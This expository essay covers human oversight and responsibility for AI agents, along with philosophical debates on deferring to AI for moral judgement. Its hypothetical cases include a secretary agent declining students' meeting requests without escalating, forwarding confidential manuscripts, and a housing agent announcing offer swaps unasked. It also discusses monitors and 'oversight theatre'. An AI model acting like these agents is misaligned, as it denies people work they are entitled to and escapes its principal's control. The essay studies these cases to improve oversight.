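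Managers treat their staff in a similar way. Peter Drucker advised them to set goals and constraints, leave the subordinate to do the work, and assess the results. But a manager can ask an employee whether they understand why something matters, and new employees pick up unwritten rules from their colleagues. An agent has not learned the rules this way, and a conversation may not change how it behaves next time. The researcher therefore has to write down much of what a human secretary would learn on the job.

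### The normative agenda

Baum and colleagues call the written version a normative agenda. It sets out the conditions on which the principal delegates, and it has four kinds of content. The researcher's might include these entries:

- Purposes: what the agent should pursue, and which aim comes first if two conflict. It should answer routine mail within a day, but careful replies matter more than quick ones.
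- Authorisation boundaries: which actions, tools, data and people are within its scope. It may decline journalists, but it may not send unpublished manuscripts outside the group.
- Considerations: the values, duties and norms it should weigh where no rule settles the matter. Mentoring students matters more than publicity.
- Escalation triggers: the conditions under which it must stop and hand the matter to her. It must ask before it declines a third student in the same week.

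With this trigger, she would have seen seven requests in the invented week rather than 30. Two students would still have received refusals that she never saw.

She does not have to invent the whole agenda, because many of its entries come with her roles. Those roles can conflict, for example when a student needs urgent help on the day a funder expects a report. She has to settle such conflicts in the agenda or instruct the agent to ask.

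The agent would still need considerations even if its list of rules were longer. It may normally decline unsolicited media requests, but an old collaborator who is now a journalist might send one. The researcher could add an exception for collaborators, but that exception would soon need its own exceptions. Baum and colleagues adopt as a working assumption the philosopher Jonathan Dancy's view that the same fact can count for an action in one case and against it in another. If that view is right, no set of rules can be complete, so the agent has to weigh reasons as well as follow rules.

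The researcher can make the agenda flexible enough to cover more cases, but she does so partly by delegating more judgement to the agent. A ban on sending manuscripts leaves the agent almost nothing to decide, while an instruction to weigh mentoring against publicity leaves it most of the decision.

### Making the agenda bind

An agenda is useful only if something makes the agent follow it. Baum and colleagues group the mechanisms for this into three types. Alignment shapes the agent's dispositions so that it responds to the reasons in the agenda. Internal containment builds limits into the agent's decision-making software that apply whatever its dispositions are. In a design by Jahn and colleagues, one module works out which types of action are permissible, another picks the most useful of these, and a guard enforces the limits while the agent runs. External containment uses network or operating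 system restrictions, along with monitors that stop the agent and call a person.

The secretary agent also forwards unpublished manuscripts when a colleague asks and the paper is relevant. Each message is reasonable on its own, but after half a dozen, confidential work is circulating more widely than the researcher would have allowed. An aligned agent would notice this and hold back. A mail server that blocks manuscripts from leaving the university would work even if the agent did not notice, but it would also stop the researcher from sending drafts to outside co-authors.

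Hard limits protect confidentiality better than they protect mentoring, because a server cannot block the neglect of students. A monitor can count refusals by type of sender, but only if someone has already decided to track students. For duties like mentoring, the researcher therefore depends more on the agent's dispositions and her own later checks.

### Specification, runtime and inspection

Those checks belong to a cycle with three phases. In the specification phase, the researcher writes the agenda and may test it on a simulated agent. At runtime, the agent acts under that agenda. In the inspection phase, she compares what the agent did with what she wrote and revises the agenda. Baum and colleagues call this a spiral because each turn should improve the agenda.

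She can learn about her own commitments through inspection. She may never have written down that students come before journalists, and may realise she believes it only when she sees nine refusals. Inspection also reveals cases that the agenda didn't settle, and gives students and collaborators a chance to object. Some inspection happens within a single session, some every week, and some only when her job changes.

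The cycle has three technical requirements. The technology must let her state reasons with exceptions, without reducing them to a closed list of rules. It must keep records that she can actually read, since a million justifications would be useless to her. It must also apply her revisions to the agent before the next round, without a full retraining each time. Baum and colleagues think that current agents probably don't meet these requirements. They conclude that if anticipatory oversight is necessary for high-risk agents, people should delay deploying those agents until the technology can support it.

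A more basic weakness is that the cycle improves through mistakes, so somebody has to suffer the first ones. Students can usually rebook a meeting, but the researcher cannot recall a manuscript that six people have read, and the council cannot take back a flat once a family has moved in. Where a mistake would be permanent, the first round should be simulated. The council could run its agent on last year's applicants and inspect the results before any family receives an offer.

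### Responsibility gaps

Suppose one student misses so much supervision that she fails her degree. Who is responsible? Matthias starts from the usual practice with machines. The manual describes what a machine will do in normal operation, so an operator who uses it as specified has control of it and accepts responsibility for the results. If a fault makes it do something else, the manufacturer is responsible.

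Machines that learn while in use upset this arrangement. Matthias describes a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory. Such machines learn by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over some of these machines' actions to be fairly held responsible for them. He argues that society must either give up the machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap. A language model can raise the same problem even if it does not learn while in use, because no manual could list everything it might write.

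Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, denies that there is a gap in blame. Matthias seems to require full and direct control for responsibility, but partial control is enough, and people who put a risky system into use have at least partial control. If they neither intended the harm nor acted carelessly, and could not have controlled what happened, nobody deserves blame, so no blame is left unassigned. The same is true when an attentive driver kills a pedestrian who suddenly runs into the road, even though the death is terrible.

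This is a good answer about individual accidents, but it does less to address a worry about accidents in general that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) raise in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*. If AI systems give more people fair excuses, those people have less incentive to prevent harm, and victims are less likely to be compensated. The problem can arise without machines that learn, because bureaucracies and companies have long spread decisions over so many people that none is clearly to blame. With an automated car, those involved may include its driver, the manufacturer, several software companies, other drivers whose data trained the system, and the agencies that regulate traffic and license drivers.

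Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four responsibility gaps. A culpability gap arises when a harm seems to warrant blame but everyone involved has a legitimate excuse, as after an avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented. A moral accountability gap arises when people cannot explain their own conduct to one another. For example, a doctor may be unable to explain to a patient a diagnosis that came from software. A public accountability gap arises when officials cannot explain a decision to citizens, perhaps because a private contractor's data analysts now exercise much of the discretion. An active responsibility gap arises when the people who design or use a system are unaware of their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

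The council could have all four gaps at once. The officer may have a good excuse for missing the clock rule in Scheme 1 and be unable to tell a family why the model ranked that scheme first. The council may be unable to explain the ranking to the public either, and the officer may think the supplier should have checked it. Khomkhunsorn accepts that the gaps other than culpability are real, and blames them partly on a "moral buffer", the psychological distance people feel from an action when automation carries it out.

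Blame can also fall on someone who does not deserve it. Madeleine Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human may take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation. The officer is the obvious person to blame because she signed the form.

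### Answerability without fault

Baum and colleagues adopt Kiener's idea of strict moral answerability, which separates explaining from taking the blame. The word "strict" comes from criminal law, where some offences require no intention, recklessness or negligence. Under strict moral answerability, the researcher owes her students an explanation of the refusals even if she did nothing wrong.

Baum and colleagues start from the researcher's duty, as part of her role, to guard against harm to her students and collaborators. Her agenda puts this duty into a form that an agent can follow. They claim that once she has delegated her mail, guarding against harm consists in writing and maintaining the agenda. They also adopt the legal philosopher R. A. Duff's principle that people answer afterwards for what they had a duty to guard against beforehand. Judging her responsibility therefore means asking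 whether her agenda and checks were adequate, not whether she foresaw a particular refusal.

The most important claim is that guarding consists in maintaining the agenda. One objection is that the researcher might also have a duty not to use an agent at all, but Baum and colleagues count that decision as part of maintaining the agenda. They also exclude people who maintain it only as a formality. This makes the claim defensible but less informative, because "maintaining the agenda" now covers nearly everything a careful person would do.

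If a student demands an explanation, the researcher can justify the refusals by arguing that the agent ranked the requests correctly. Or she can excuse them by admitting that the agenda was defective but showing that she could not reasonably have known. She might also argue that the harm lay outside her role or that the agent did not cause it, and if none of these replies works, she can apologise. She is open to blame only if she has neither a justification nor an excuse. The student is still entitled to an answer even if nobody can reconstruct why the agent declined a particular meeting.

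The philosopher David Shoemaker objects to holding people answerable for unforeseeable harm. On his view, a person is answerable for something only if she had the opportunity, in the situation itself, to respond to the reasons against it. If a confidential draft leaks through a kind of exchange nobody had seen before, the researcher had no such opportunity. Kiener replies that she had an earlier opportunity to respond to the reasons against a leak, by taking precautions against leaks in general.

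Kiener's reply works if she is asked to account for her precautions, but it does not help her explain why this draft leaked on this day. The affected collaborator may want both explanations, and will probably find the account of precautions less satisfying. That account is still more than Matthias's lift passenger gets. The lift's manufacturer could admit that it did not foresee the wait on the 34th floor and still explain why it installed no limit on waiting times.

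Strict answerability therefore deals mainly with the moral accountability gap. It ensures that somebody owes an explanation, but it doesn't make anyone blameworthy when nobody was at fault. Baum and colleagues also leave open who should pay compensation. Strict answerability also risks creating new crumple zones, since the public may not distinguish a person who has to explain a disaster from a person who caused it. Part of the protection against this is that several people can each owe a full explanation. Baum and colleagues reject the idea that responsibility is a pie, in which a larger slice for the researcher means a smaller one for the company that provides the agent.

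### Four failures

They divide failures according to where in the cycle they occur. The examples in this table apply their scheme to the students' meetings.

| Failure | Example | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The researcher never writes that students have priority. | The researcher |
| Translation | She writes it, but the software turns it into a keyword filter that misses most students' messages. | The provider |
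| Compliance | The software represents her rule correctly, but the agent declines the students anyway. | The provider |
| Inspection | The log shows the pattern, but she does not read it, or nobody could read it. | The researcher if she neglected it, the provider if the log is unreadable |

Even when the provider is at fault, the researcher may also owe an explanation, because the harm fell within her role. Real cases probably won't fit the table so neatly. If she writes "give students reasonable priority" and the agent declines nine of them, the provider can call her instruction vague and she can reply that the software misread it. When instructions are in ordinary language, there is no clear line between bad specification and bad translation. A record of tests before deployment would help, because it would show how the agent had interpreted the same sentence when both sides were satisfied.

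*Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) offers software teams a way to look for such problems at the design stage. The method is aimed particularly at "proxy gaps", where a generative agent stands in for a person but acts independently enough to weaken that person's knowledge and control. An analyst compares what the system does with what each human role involves, identifies where responsibility might be lost, and derives a requirement for human oversight, recording each step of the reasoning in a table. In a user study, experts gave the resulting documents higher average scores than those from a standard method on six of seven measures of quality. Most participants were students and the method has not been tried in an industrial project, so the study is better evidence that people can use the method than that it prevents harm.

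Baum and colleagues' scheme covers one person who supervises one or more agents. They explicitly exclude cases in which several people share the oversight or the principal is an institution. Both are true of the council's case, since the officer answers to the council and the council answers to the public. The officer can use the scheme to work out what to write down and what she owes the families, but it does not settle how she, her manager and the councillors should divide the work of inspection, which is largely what the public accountability gap is about.

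### Luck and the appearance of control

Two researchers might write identical agendas that don't mention students. One researcher's students happen to ask for meetings early and get them. The other's ask late, and one of them fails her degree. Philosophers call it moral luck when people's moral standing seems to depend on something outside their control. Baum and colleagues admit that this luck remains under their proposal, though its source changes. The researcher's luck now lies in whether her agenda happened to cover the cases that arose, rather than in how the agent happened to act.

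They argue that strictness stops people from treating bad luck as proof of fault, since a researcher is answerable however the cases turn out. That is right in principle, but nobody is likely to demand an explanation from the researcher whose students got their meetings. Her agenda has the same flaw, and she may not find out until next year. Routine inspection is fairer than waiting for complaints because it can expose the flaw in both agendas.

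A more serious objection is that agendas, logs and reviews can look like control when there is none. A council could produce all three to satisfy an auditor while its agent carried on as before. Baum and colleagues call this "oversight theatre" and say their proposal makes it easier to detect but does not prevent it. Detection is easier, for instance, because an agenda that gives reasons is harder to fake than a form with ticked boxes, and because an inspector who has to read a week of decisions must do more than confirm that a log exists.

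A variant of the refusal-letter test would detect this more directly. The council could delete the entry on disabled applicants from a copy of the agenda and run the agent on the same 40 files with and without it, several times each. If the offers are the same, the entry had no effect in those cases. Either the other entries already protected disabled applicants or nothing did, and the council could tell which from the offers. This tests the effect of the agenda, but not whether anyone reads the logs.

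Inspection takes time, and the proposal depends on employers to provide it. Baum and colleagues say that a deployment that overburdens an unsupported person will fail even if the technology is sound. People who want to contest a decision also need recognised standing and the resources to use it, and a family on a waiting list may lack both.

### Options nobody foresaw

Limits written in advance may not cover something nobody had thought of. In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) imagines an automated car factory in which a person only presses the start button. One day a part is missing, and instead of halting, the robots redesign the car to do without it. The car works but differs from the blueprint. Calderonio thinks it may be too much to hold the person entirely responsible for a result they could neither foresee nor control. But he denies that the machines decided anything, since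 they were running a program that allowed them to adapt.

The factory's owners could have limited the new design without foreseeing it. A rule that the robots must stop whenever the car will depart from the blueprint covers every redesign, even one no engineer could imagine, but requiring only that the finished car pass its tests would have allowed this one. Kiener's point about precautions applies here too, because the owners could have chosen between these rules before anyone pressed the button.

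The council can do the same with the scheme that lets families swap offers. Its agenda could require the agent to ask before taking any action that would change who gets a flat or that the council could not reverse. The agent would only have to predict what a swap would do, whereas a trigger based on novelty would require it to determine whether the officer had ever thought of swaps.

Prediction can also fail. An email telling 40 families that they may swap may be harder to reverse than it looks. Even if the council sends a correction an hour later, two families may already have agreed on an exchange, and one of them may have given notice to a landlord. In work by Kilov and colleagues, cited by Baum and colleagues, language models did well on neatly prepared moral cases but had trouble picking out what mattered from a mass of irrelevant detail. The families' files are closer to the second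 kind of material.

A stricter agenda would list the actions that the agent may take and forbid everything else. This rules out all unforeseen actions, provided that the list is narrow enough. "Send email" would be too broad, as it allows the announcement about swaps. The agent could no longer carry out a good idea by itself, but it could still propose one. The council could therefore tightly limit the agent's actions while placing few limits on its suggestions. It would keep the benefit of novel options and lose only the time saved by not asking, which is not much for 25 flats a month.

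The same division would suit the secretary agent less well, because its main benefit is speed. She could still let it act freely on routine replies, but only let it propose actions that would send out confidential work. Limits on action also don't prevent a list like the officer's 20 schemes from steering her choice before any agent has acted.

### Personal assistants

The secretary agent works within one job, but an assistant that also books its user's holidays and negotiates her contracts has no single role to set its limits. *Is Meaningful Human Control Over Personalised AI Assistants Possible?* (Kuilman, Nyholm and colleagues, 2025) adapts four general properties of meaningful human control to such assistants. The user should know what the assistant must and must not do. She should be able to understand its course of action and ask about it. She or somebody else should be able to watch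 its decisions and intervene. She should also know where a course of action is leading and what its consequences will be.

Kuilman and colleagues then found they could not turn these requirements into a definite design. One difficulty is deciding what the assistant's duties are. If it negotiates a job for her, it might accept the best-paid offer even though the job offers no chance of advancement. If every assistant bargains as greedily as possible, some people will bear most of the burden and everybody may be worse off. An assistant designed to consider other people's welfare may have to negotiate with a greedy one.

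It is also difficult to decide what counts as her wishes. The assistant could go by what she asks for, what her past behaviour suggests, or what she would want if she were better informed. The last may produce better results, but she will find the assistant's choices harder to understand. If it turns down a job she liked, she may assume it knows better when it has made a mistake, and so fail to intervene.

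An assistant may serve a group as well as its user. Kuilman and colleagues imagine one that leaves flights out of a user's travel options because other people's preferences outweigh her wish to arrive quickly. They note that this assistant might be under meaningful human control, but not hers. She might not even realise that anything was missing, because she would see a normal list of trains.

Ezio Di Nucci describes a "control paradox" in which people give up direct control over a task because they expect better or easier results, but in doing so risk losing control altogether. An assistant that manages more of a person's life is more useful to her, but also to a hacker or to a company that wants to influence what she buys.

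When Kuilman and colleagues wrote, technology companies had been vague about what these assistants would do, and some of the open questions will be answered as the products mature. An agenda would help with others. For example, a user could write that the assistant must follow her stated wishes and tell her whenever it thinks they are unwise. But the agenda will not determine how greedily the assistant should bargain with strangers, who have no part in writing it. She also has no auditor or line manager, and she may have bought the assistant to avoid paperwork.

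### Records of AI-assisted reasoning

The researcher or the officer needs more than a log of the agent's actions to answer for a decision. If a family asks why the officer chose Scheme 1, the log can show when the system ranked it first but not whether she thought about it. Loi (2026), in *The Journal of Prompt Engineered (Moral) Philosophy*, argues for recording the human side of such work. The paper is about research in ethics, where readers could once infer from a careful text that somebody had thought carefully, but a language model can now produce every outward sign of careful thought without anyone having done the thinking.

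Loi proposes that a record is adequate if readers can tell from it where human judgement operated, how the work developed, including changes of direction, and whether there is good reason to believe that the author understood and endorsed the result. The proposed record contains a declaration of how the author used AI, an index, an argument that the record is adequate, documents from the working process, and development records. Language models drafted Loi's own paper under his direction, and its archive follows this plan. He claims only that the archive shows that such a record is feasible, and leaves it to other philosophers to judge whether this one is adequate.

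Loi's reason for keeping records is a philosopher's integrity before a community that disagrees about what ethical inquiry is. That reason does not carry over directly to the council, where the officer has to explain an allocation to the people it affects. But the three questions suit her well. Her record could list the 20 schemes, note which ones she read and why she rejected the others, and show any changes she made to the winner. The most useful entry would be her reason for departing from the system's ranking, if she did. If she followed the ranking, the record should show what she checked first.

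People have reasons not to keep honest records. Loi argues that admitting to AI assistance can damage a scholar's reputation, so the pressure to understate the AI's role is greatest for the most important work. An officer whose allocation might end up in court is under similar pressure. A model can also fabricate the record, including a plausible number of human corrections. Loi's defence is that different philosophers look for different things, so no single fake will satisfy all of them. He acknowledges that this defence would fail if one view of good authorship became dominant. It is weaker still for a council whose auditors all use the same checklist.

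A log that software records as events happen is harder to falsify than a note written afterwards. If the log shows that the officer had Scheme 1 open for five minutes and never opened the other 19, a later memorandum cannot make her choice look careful. But the log does not show whether she understood Scheme 1. To check, an auditor could ask her to explain, without the file in front of her, why Scheme 1 houses only two of the eight disabled applicants.

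## Arguments for and against deferring to a system on moral questions

An officer who can answer the auditor has understood her choice. Suppose another officer cannot, because she asked the system which of the 20 schemes was fairest and trusted its answer. The answer was right, so no family has a complaint about the result. Philosophers disagree about whether she still did something wrong, and whether it matters that she asked a machine rather than a colleague.

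### The case for an artificial moral adviser

People often fall short of their own moral standards. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of someone who wants to recycle an empty cup but doesn't know what it is made of or where the contents of each bin go. They describe three kinds of failing. People lack information or use it badly, as when fear of an outcome makes it seem more likely. They also make judgements that conflict with their principles, as when racist intuitions distort the judgements of committed egalitarians. And they fail to do what they have judged right, because of weak will or even low blood sugar. Governments have similar trouble. In the 1990s, outbreaks of plague in Zaire and India led to military quarantines, while HIV, tuberculosis and malaria did not, though they caused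 more illness and death.

Giubilini and Savulescu, building on earlier work by Savulescu and Maslen, propose software that gathers the relevant facts and ranks the options by how well they fit the user's values. A user could ask it for a restaurant that pays its staff properly, or for eggs that really are free-range. If she couldn't state her values, she would answer questions about what she thinks is right in various situations, and the software would work out a set of rules from her answers.

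Giubilini and Savulescu model their proposed software adviser on the "ideal observer" of the philosopher Roderick Firth, who explained moral statements by how such an observer would react to them. Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact, can hold them all in mind at once, has no stake in the matter, is free of passion, and judges consistently. The adviser would share the last three traits, but it would take its values from the user. Its advice would therefore take the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this". Giubilini and Savulescu argue that this respects people's autonomy, because they choose the principles and the software helps them comply.

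This argument fits the officer's situation. She believes that disabled applicants should not lose out, but she has 40 files and one hour. An adviser that read every file and warned her that Scheme 1 houses two of the eight disabled applicants would help her act on that belief better than she could alone. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, similarly argue that AI could reduce ignorance, confusion and bias in moral judgement, and use the allocation of donor kidneys as their test case. Software that lists its criteria and their weights is also easier to challenge than a doctor's hunch.

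However, conditional advice is only as good as the principles behind it, and it would help a bigot apply bigoted principles consistently. Principles can also conflict. If one restaurant treats animals well and another treats its staff well, the software cannot rank them until somebody decides how much each consideration matters, which is most of the moral judgement involved. The software could infer the weights from the user's past answers, but her answers about restaurants are a poor guide to her views on housing.

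The philosopher Eric Dietrich makes the stronger claim that machines should take over moral decisions. The third failing gives this claim some support, because good advice does not help people who are too weak-willed to follow it. But a machine that decided for everyone could not take its principles from each user. Somebody would have to choose them, and people disagree about moral principles. An error in those principles would also affect everyone at once, and users could not ignore it as they can ignore bad advice.

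### Right answers taken on trust

Alison Hills argues that a person who accepts a moral claim on trust lacks understanding, even if the claim is true. On most other subjects, people accept claims on trust without objection. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) point out in *Rage against the authority machines* that people can know that Constantine XI was the last emperor of Byzantium without having lived in the fifteenth century. But an officer who accepts on trust that a scheme is fair cannot explain its fairness to a family, or tell whether the verdict will still hold next month, when the lifts in some of the flats keep breaking down.

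Landes and colleagues contrast deferring with being inspired. Rahij can tell Sonja that it is raining, or he can point to the window so that she sees the rain. If she later learns that he is a liar, she has reason to doubt what he told her but not what she saw.

Even an unreliable source can provide inspiration. In another of their examples, Sonja, a biologist, has a running joke with Rahij that each has messed up the statistics in their latest paper. One day the joke makes her think back over her draft, and she realises she has made a real mistake. A language model could prompt a moral insight in the same way, whether or not it understands anything. Landes and colleagues also cite research showing that professional Go players played better after observing how Go programs play, and they suggest that artificial advisers might provide new ways of thinking about morality. The officer can therefore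 use the system's idea of letting families swap offers without deferring to it on whether swaps are fair.

Hills's objection applies to accepting a moral verdict without understanding why it is right, whether the verdict comes from a wise friend or a machine. If the officer adopts a colleague's verdict without asking for reasons, she understands no more than if she had asked a machine. But a colleague's explanation could help her understand why the verdict is right, and so could a machine's.

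Deferring can also be the better choice. An officer who knows she is prejudiced against some of the families should probably trust a fairer colleague's judgement over her own, because those families need a fair allocation more than they need an officer who understands why it is fair.

Still, she usually has better grounds for trusting the colleague. She has watched the colleague handle difficult cases for years and knows when their judgement tends to fail. A machine's moral record is harder to establish because people disagree about the right answers. No one can check a verdict on which family deserves a flat the way they can check a weather forecast against the weather.

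### Losing the skill

Robert Howell objects that a person who regularly takes moral answers on trust may stunt their own judgement. Shannon Vallor calls this "moral deskilling". She argues that people become good at acting morally by practising, and that they must learn to notice what matters in each situation because no single procedure works everywhere. Landes and colleagues compare moral deskilling to the way people who constantly rely on GPS lose their sense of direction.

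Vallor thinks moral skill is valuable in itself, as part of a good character, so losing it is different from losing the ability to read a map, which may be acceptable if you have a phone that works. A practical danger is that people who have only followed advice will be no better at acting well when the adviser is unavailable. Landes and colleagues add that advice alone doesn't give anyone better motives, which they regard as the minimum for moral improvement. For example, an officer who follows a fair ranking every month may care no more about the families at the end of the year than she did at the start.

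The comparison with GPS makes deskilling plausible, but it does not show whether moral judgement would fade, or how fast. Advice also does not always reduce practice. The person with the empty cup was not exercising moral judgement when she guessed which bin to use, so she loses no practice when software tells her. An adviser that pointed out moral problems she had never noticed might even give her more practice.

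A person who telephoned a friend about every decision would also lose practice at making them. Friends make this less likely because they are sometimes busy and eventually ask what the caller thinks, whereas a chatbot is available at any hour and keeps answering. Deskilling is therefore a reason to ask less often rather than to stop asking altogether. The officer could write down her own choice of scheme before she looks at the system's ranking, which would keep her in practice and still let her use the ranking to catch mistakes.

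Lara and Deckers instead suggest a Socratic adviser, which asks questions and leaves the answers to the user. It might ask the officer why a family should lose its place because of a refusal, and whether she would say the same of someone who cannot climb stairs. Landes and colleagues consider this the most promising design, because the user has to work out the answer and may come to care about it.

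But questions can steer people too. A system that always asked about stairs and never about overcrowding would influence the allocation without recommending anything. A dialogue also takes time, and saving time was one of the main reasons to use an adviser. Questions make sense when the officer is deciding what matters, and direct answers when she needs to know how many disabled applicants a scheme houses.

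### The dignity argument

In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka objects to handing some decisions to a machine even if it always reaches the same verdict a human expert would. The argument concerns judges, doctors and others whose roles give them duties to particular people, as well as citizens, who have duties to one another.

Susienka's argument relies on Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect, the respect people are owed simply because they are human moral agents. When a judge sends someone to prison for life, Susienka thinks this respect requires a person to "bear the moral weight" of the decision. That person must endorse the judgement for this particular defendant, aware of what it will do to their life. A judge who only reports a system's output doesn't bear that weight. Susienka doesn't think a machine can bear it either, because it lacks self-consciousness and doesn't share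 human vulnerability.

People who hand over decisions also lose the experience of making them. A judge who has to pass a harsh sentence in person, for example, has to keep asking whether the law should be so harsh. Susienka draws on John Dewey's idea that democracy depends on citizens having "effective responsibility" for their society, and fears that they will lose this sense of responsibility if software infers their interests from data and acts for them. She concludes that people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that the public should deliberate about which ones.

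One reply is that a human could review each verdict and override it. Susienka doubts that reviewers would override verdicts very often, given the pressure to conform and the efficiency the system was meant to deliver. She may be right about how institutions behave, but a judge who studied a machine's proposed sentence, made up his own mind and then adopted it would satisfy her principle.

Her complaint that AI treats people as statistics is less convincing. She says she deserves a judgement about her own case, not a report about people who resemble her in a few respects. That is a fair objection to a risk score based on someone's postcode, but it applies less well to a language model that reads one family's letters. Doctors also rely on what happened to other patients. A human decision doesn't guarantee recognition either, since an officer can sign 25 offers without thinking about any of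 the families.

Susienka concedes that AI may sometimes be the best option overall, for instance where the alternative is a long delay. She also accepts that some people may prefer an AI judge because courts in their country have a history of treating people like them unfairly, and she does not want to stop them. But she holds that something is lost even in these cases, and that people should admit it.

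On this argument, a judge may ask a wise friend what sentence to give. But if he gave the friend's answer without making up his own mind, the defendant could object just as strongly as if it had come from a machine. The friend can bear the moral weight of the decision but has no duty to this defendant. Susienka similarly says that even a machine that could bear that weight would lack the relevant relationship. The argument therefore applies mainly to people who make decisions about others. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to change careers may be unwise, but is not denying anyone else a human decision.

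### Choices that reasons do not settle

The arguments so far rest on the assumption that there is a right answer to find. Joseph Raz described a person who must choose between a career in law and one as a clarinettist, where neither would be better. The careers do not seem exactly equally good either. If they were, a slightly higher salary would make law the better choice, and for most people torn between the two, it would not.

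In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang calls such options "on a par". Each is better than the other in some respects, and they can be compared, but neither is at least as good as the other overall. A choice between them is a hard choice, and her examples include whether to be a physician or an architect and whether to live in the country or the city. When a choice is difficult instead because the facts are uncertain or a concept is vague, she thinks people may flip a coin. In a hard choice, nothing about the options themselves permits a coin flip, although an outside reason such as saving time might.

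People can instead commit to one option. On Chang's wider theory, as Kozlovski explains it, committing creates a new reason in that option's favour, and so helps to determine who the person becomes. The clarinettist makes music the better choice for her by committing to it, rather than discovering that it was better all along.

Chang thinks machines that choose for people will become widespread whatever anyone says, and that attempts to restrict them to an advisory role will probably fail. She therefore proposes designing them to recognise hard choices and bring in a human at that point. Current designs make no room for such choices, because a system that scores every option can only report a winner or a tie. A winner hides the fact that the person could reasonably have chosen otherwise, and a tie suggests flipping a coin when the person could have committed to one of the options.

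Hard choices are difficult to recognise, however. Villiger (2026) points out in *AI-assisted rational decision-making* that a person's behaviour does not reveal them. Someone who finds tennis and football on a par and commits to tennis will keep choosing it, just like someone who always preferred tennis. Villiger suggests that a system could instead look for warning signs, such as options that serve different kinds of value, where neither value dominates and the data fit several explanations equally well. Such a system would probably flag too many choices, but a person can easily dismiss a false alarm.

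Commitment makes most sense when people are choosing for themselves. Suppose two families have equally serious but very different claims on Flat 12, one because of a child's asthma and the other because of violence at their last address. If the officer commits to the first family because she wants to be someone who puts children first, the second family can fairly ask why they should lose a home because of her self-image. A lottery might treat them better, since it gives both families the same chance. Chang's exception for outside reasons might allow this, with fairness as the reason. The council could also commit as a body, by debating in public whether sick children come first and then applying its answer to everyone. Either way, the system should show the officer that the families' claims don't settle the matter, rather than rank one first by half a point.

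### Why hard choices trouble tracking and tracing

Kozlovski argues that hard choices cause problems for both tracking and tracing. A system can follow the balance of human reasons only if that balance favours one action, and in a hard choice it does not. A system that follows only good reasons has the same problem. In a choice between careers in law and as a clarinettist, for example, the reasons for each are all good. Moral limits on what the system may consider can remove some options but may still leave two on a par.

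If every reason had a precise value for how closely it bears on an action, ranking the reasons would always produce a winner, but Kozlovski objects that those values would be invented. He imagines an officer deciding how to respond to soldiers who have mutinied over unpaid wages, weighing justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation. A program could assign each consideration a number and calculate the ideal punishment, but Kozlovski thinks this is obviously absurd, because several responses are reasonable and no calculation can show that one is best.

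A defender of tracking could require only that a system never pick an option that human reasons rule out. A program could then pass by choosing either law or the clarinet, but not by recommending burglary. This weaker requirement is sensible, but it means that human reasons no longer explain the final choice.

Hard choices also complicate the test in which the council changes one fact in a family's letter. If two families' claims are on a par, a small addition to one may leave them on a par, just as a small pay rise leaves careers in law and music on a par. An agent that makes the same choice with and without the new fact might be ignoring it or treating it correctly. The council should therefore test with facts that ought to decide the case, such as the lack of a lift for someone who cannot climb stairs.

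Tracing becomes a problem when someone has to explain the choice. Suppose a system recommends giving a donated organ to patient A rather than patient B, and cites A's age. If the case is a hard choice, other factors favour B just as reasonably, so A's age cannot explain why A came first. To explain the decision to patient B, the doctor would need to know what trade-offs the designers had built into the system. If the only concern is whether she is to blame, it may be enough to show that the system used no bad reason, such as race.

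Kozlovski also discusses attributability, or whether a decision reflects the values of the person who made it. If the doctor accepts the recommendation without knowing what values it is based on, the choice reflects the designers' values, or nobody's. Because both patients are reasonable choices, she may also see no reason to object. By accepting many defensible recommendations, she could gradually give up the part of her job that depended on her values.

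Bryce Goodman argues that a system should make no recommendation when the reasons do not settle a choice. Kozlovski worries that such a system would be of little use if these cases are common. It could still set out the reasons on each side and rule out the bad options, which might be most of the work of deciding. An officer allocating 25 flats can handle a few cases that the system returns undecided, but a hospital could not wait long to allocate an organ that will soon be unusable. People need to debate the trade-offs in organ allocation beforehand, so that the doctor can explain the rule they chose.

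### Easy choices and transformative ones

Villiger compares hard choices with two other kinds, and assumes throughout that the AI is unbiased and draws correct conclusions from its data. A choice is easy if the person could in principle rank the options by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose someone is deciding whether to eat shellfish for the first time, with about a 3% chance of an allergic reaction. She gives a good meal a value of 10, a reaction −100 and a plate of pasta 6. The shellfish is then worth (0.97 × 10) + (0.03 × −100), or 6.7, so she should order it. If she dreads a reaction twice as much, the total falls to 3.7 and she should have the pasta. AI can find the probability of a reaction for her, and talking to it may help her work out how much she dreads one.

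The system can also suggest options the housing officer had missed, which is usually an advantage. But Villiger notes that extra options can lead to a worse choice if they are worse on average and come in no useful order. Suppose she has time to read three schemes. If the list has five in random order, she has a 60% chance of reading the best one. If the system adds 15 worse schemes, her chance drops to 15%. A good ranking would solve the problem, but she would then depend on it.

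Villiger thinks AI can help people commit when they face hard choices. Someone torn between medicine and philosophy might talk it over with a chatbot and realise that she wants to be responsible for other people's wellbeing. Or she might find a reason in its text that she had not thought of and adopt it. Villiger accepts that simply doing what the chatbot says would defeat the purpose, but argues that a reason becomes a person's own when they recognise and endorse it. This is reasonable, since people often adopt reasons from novels and friends. But it is hard for someone to be sure that they endorsed a reason rather than just liked how it sounded.

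In a transformative choice, the person cannot know the value of an outcome without living through it. The standard example, from the philosopher L. A. Paul, is becoming a parent. Nobody knows beforehand what parenthood will be like for them, and it may also change what they value. Someone who loved parties may come to prefer evenings at home.

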